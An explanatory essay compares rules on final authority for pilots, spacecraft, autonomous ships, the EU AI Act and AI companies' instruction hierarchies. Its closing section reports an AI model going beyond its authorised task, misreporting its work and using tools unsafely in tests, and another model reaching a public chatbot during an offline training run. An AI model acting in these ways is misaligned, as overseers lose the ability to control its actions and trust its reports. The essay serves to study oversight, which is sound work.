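Pilots, astronauts and ships' masters already work under rules about who has final authority, and AI companies have begun to write similar rules for their agents. Most of these rules give that authority to a person, but they differ in how long a machine may act before that person can step in and in who is accountable for the result.

| Arrangement | Who decides normally | Who decides in an emergency | Who can override | Who answers afterwards |
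|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on a collision course | The pilot, following a controller's instructions | The pilot, following the collision-avoidance system | The pilot, if obeying would endanger the aircraft | The pilot, the airline and the air traffic service |
| Fighter about to hit the ground | The pilot | The flight computer, for a few seconds | The pilot | The pilot and the air force |
| International Space Station | The flight director on Earth | The commander on board | The commander, for safety and urgent work | The space agencies |
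| Uncrewed spacecraft | Controllers, through commands sent in advance | The spacecraft, by entering safe mode | Controllers, after the radio delay | The mission team |
| Autonomous cargo ship | The navigation system, within a plan the master has approved | The master, with a preset fallback | The master and authorised operators | The master |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | Varies with the system | The person overseeing it | The same person | The provider and the organisation using it |
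| AI agent from OpenAI or Anthropic | The user, within limits set by a business and the AI company | No separate emergency authority | The AI company's fixed rules | Depends on other laws and contracts |

### Aviation

US federal rules give the pilot in command, whose licence is evidence of her ability, both direct responsibility for an aircraft and final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, she may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but she must explain the breach in writing if the regulator asks.

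In ordinary flight, a pilot follows the instructions of an air traffic controller, who keeps aircraft apart. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system as a last resort. If two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems exchange radio signals and select opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears an advisory to climb and the other to descend. On most airliners, the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

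In 2002, international rules did not make clear what pilots should do if their aircraft's collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller disagreed. On the night of 1 July, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two stations, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his warning system.

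| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | The onboard systems advised the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of these advisories, repeated his instruction |

The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, while the Boeing's crew descended as their collision-avoidance system instructed. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

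The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed their systems, or if neither aircraft had carried one. The danger came from having two sources of instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. German investigators criticised the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. The same kind of conflict had already nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001.

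International rules now require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance system's advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The system's advice therefore takes priority over the controller's instructions, usually for less than a minute, while the pilot keeps a narrow right to refuse it. This makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advice and update it about once a second, whereas the controller's radar picture is several seconds old and doesn't show what the systems have advised.

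In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic company of negligent homicide. The court held them responsible for how the company had organised the night shift, although they had made no decision during those 43 seconds. This is close to what Waterson and colleagues mean by a responsibility point.

Some military aircraft can take control from the pilot. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any point.

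The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying. The system therefore waits until a pilot who knew about the danger would already have pulled up, so when it intervenes, the pilot probably doesn't know about the danger or can't act. This works well for a pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn. It protects a disoriented pilot less reliably, because she may be certain that the system is wrong and override it.

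### Spaceflight

Mission control can run a space station from the ground because signals take almost no time to reach it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of NASA's work on autonomy, Frank (2019) explains that this arrangement allowed smaller crews and simpler, lighter vehicles. One ground team plans the use of the station's solar arrays, another plans the crew's activities, and controllers resolve any conflicts before the plans begin.

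The code of conduct for the International Space Station puts the commander under the direction of a flight director on Earth, but the commander may change the crew's daily routine on her own authority to deal with emergencies, protect equipment or do urgent safety work. Crews have also gained discretion over less important jobs. The last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station, fell behind an overfull timetable in 1973. After a frank discussion with the crew, controllers moved routine chores to a list the astronauts could work through when they liked. The HERA crews who moved their own flexible activities had more freedom, but they were in a simulation.

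A crew may be given work without authority over when to do it. In one test on the space station, an astronaut started up a rack of experiments with a single action, after which software sent 59 commands and handled faults, covering the responsibilities of three flight controllers. But flight controllers still decided when she should start the rack, and NASA only later began extending the test to let astronauts choose the time. In another test, astronauts used planning and fault-finding software to manage a water analyser and some laptops on 22 occasions over seven months. Frank reports an 88% success rate for the analyser. This is encouraging, but a failure involving the laptops would have done little harm.

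Uncrewed spacecraft must sometimes act before anyone can reply. A spacecraft that detects a serious fault typically enters safe mode: it stops non-essential work, keeps its solar panels or antenna pointing in a useful direction, and waits for instructions. The National Academies committee gives safe mode as an example of high autonomy, and suggests asking of any system whom it is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. By that test, a spacecraft in safe mode is autonomous from everyone, but only to stop its work, and people decide when it starts again.

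On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and the probe entered safe mode. Round-trip messages took about nine hours, and the team needed three days to get the probe ready for its observations again. A similar pause during the closest approach would have lost observations that nobody could repeat. For the days around the flyby, the team therefore used a different mode, in which the probe would try to recover from a fault and rejoin its timetable without waiting for Earth. People had decided in advance to put the science ahead of the extra protection of safe mode during that period.

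Whoever runs the habitat would need to make similar choices for each machine. A sample-carrying robot can usually stop safely and wait, but an air scrubber that shuts down to protect its motor may endanger everyone inside.

### Shipping

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which sets rules for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July and, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It is voluntary for now, but IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

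The code defines an agent as a person or piece of software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. These actions correspond to the four stages of work that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. Software can carry out all four stages but can't be the master.

Every ship needs a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however it operates. The master may work on shore in a remote operations centre, but if anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should display which one has control. These provisions would have removed one source of confusion at Überlingen, where two authorities were active and one did not know about the other.

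The master's part varies with the decision:

- **The voyage plan:** the navigation system can't use or change a plan until the master has checked and approved it.
- **Leaving the plan:** the system alerts the master when conditions make a deviation necessary.
- **Avoiding a collision:** the system needs a means of acting in good time and under the normal rules of the sea. The code does not require the master to approve each turn.

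On the ten-step scale of automation, the plan is at level 5 and a turn to avoid another ship could be at level 7.

When an emergency alarm sounds, trained people, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. This fits Carey's advice to make obedience depend on as little as possible.

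IMO also requires each ship to have at least one fallback state, a condition it enters when it can no longer stay within its safe operating limits. Designers have to define and test the response beforehand, and a risky ship may need several independent fallbacks. The idea resembles safe mode, but a ship that stops in a busy strait may cause a collision, so entering the fallback must not create an intolerable risk.

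The code's most demanding provision is that crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The research on awareness suggests that few people can do this after hours of watching a machine that works. To help them, the code calls for as few alerts as possible, preferably one for each situation, and for watch duties that keep people attentive. It also requires that they have ample time to understand a situation before taking charge. That may be possible on open water, but in a crowded harbour the ship may have to act before anyone understands what is wrong, and the master will still be responsible.

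The code requires the ship to keep records for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, so the master can show what happened. The organisations that develop or operate the software also need procedures for accountability. An investigator could then trace a bad turn to the software's maker, but the code doesn't specify how to divide the blame.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

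The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
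- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system at level 7 could comply, provided that someone can understand it and stop it in time. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

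The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the habitat were a workplace in Europe, a program that gave the engineer fewer repairs because it had learned that she was careless in the afternoon would probably count as high-risk, but one that used only deadlines and durations might not.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 14 is law, but there is no record yet of how authorities enforce it. Awareness of automation bias may be the hardest part to enforce, since people can know about the bias and still approve a bad suggestion.

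### Ranked instructions for AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent may receive instructions at the same time from the company that trained it, the business that built a product with it, and the person using the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the higher level wins when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, puts root-level rules that only OpenAI can change at the top, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and defaults that developers or users can override.

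For example, a user can get mockery if she asks for it, because her request outranks a default against abuse, but she can't get help making a bomb, because a root-level rule outranks her. If the habitat's scheduling program ran on such a model, the mission office might be the developer and the engineer a user. The engineer could then reorder repairs but could not lift the office's ban on switching off the scrubber. Documents the program read while working and messages from other agents would have no authority by default.

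The 2025 version also covers long tasks, where an agent should agree on a scope with the user before starting work that could have serious real-world effects. The scope includes which side effects are acceptable, how much the agent may spend, and when it must check back for approval. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. The summary in *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities, but no change to the ranking.

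Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, businesses second and users third. The order is not strict, because the constitution leaves more to the model's judgement. A business can restrict or expand what users may do, within Anthropic's limits, but may not turn the model against the users it serves. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or stop it. During long tasks, it should avoid unnecessary waiting by asking questions as it works, and should save pauses for just before a destructive action.

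Both companies therefore have people set the outer limits, but those people are mostly their own staff. The engineer's authority is final only within rules that somebody on Earth wrote months earlier, and she can't appeal against them during a leak. Those rules may protect the crew from a reckless order, but they could also hinder her in an emergency the company never considered. A pilot can legally break the rules in such an emergency, but neither company's ranking gives the user a comparable right.

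A ship's override works independently of its navigation system, but a ranking of instructions depends on the agent itself. The ranking takes effect mainly through training, so the agent has to recognise which instruction ranks higher and follow it.

### Does assigned authority hold in practice?

People often hold authority over agents by approving or refusing each action. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they received. That rate does not measure whether users read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 7 are harmful. A user who reads them all and refuses the harmful ones approves 93. A user who refuses 7 at random also approves 93, but lets through an average of 6.5 of the 7 harmful actions.

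*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from the same year, is more informative because it also covers interruptions. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

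Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, and mistakes in software are often easy to undo. It works less well when an agent could spill a sample or open a hatch, because the harm is done by the time someone interrupts. The study is also limited as evidence, because a company was measuring its own product and people who use an agent hundreds of times may have differed from other users from the start. Mirsky and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which users limit an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action.

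Limits help only if the agent keeps to them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it went beyond its authorised task without checking back, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

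Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect by becoming less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. It also reports that Jain described balancing persistence with staying within scope as difficult. For example, if the robot finds the battery cabinet locked, the lock may be stuck, or the commander may have locked it on purpose. An agent that has learned to overcome obstacles needs some way to tell these cases apart, and often the only way is to ask.

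All three accounts draw on the same Wall Street Journal report and none gives a failure rate, so they don't show how often the model exceeded its scope. But even an occasional failure matters when the agent also misreports its work. The National Academies committee cites conditions for meaningful human control that include time, understanding, the ability to intervene, freedom to choose and the ability to predict what the system will do. An agent that acts without asking takes away the commander's freedom to choose. If it also reports an inspection it never carried out, she loses her understanding of the situation too, and may confidently use her authority to make the wrong decision.

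In a separate incident on 20 September, another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during a training run, although it was supposed to be working offline. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A crew that wants to be able to stop an agent quickly has to decide who watches for alerts at night and whether that person may stop the agent without waking anyone else.

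In the Astra case, people kept the authority to decide whether to release the model, and they used it before the public could encounter the problem. But OpenAI made that decision itself, based on its own tests. Under the shipping code, by contrast, the builder of an autonomous ship would have to satisfy a government authority, or an organisation acting for it, before the ship could get its safety certificate.
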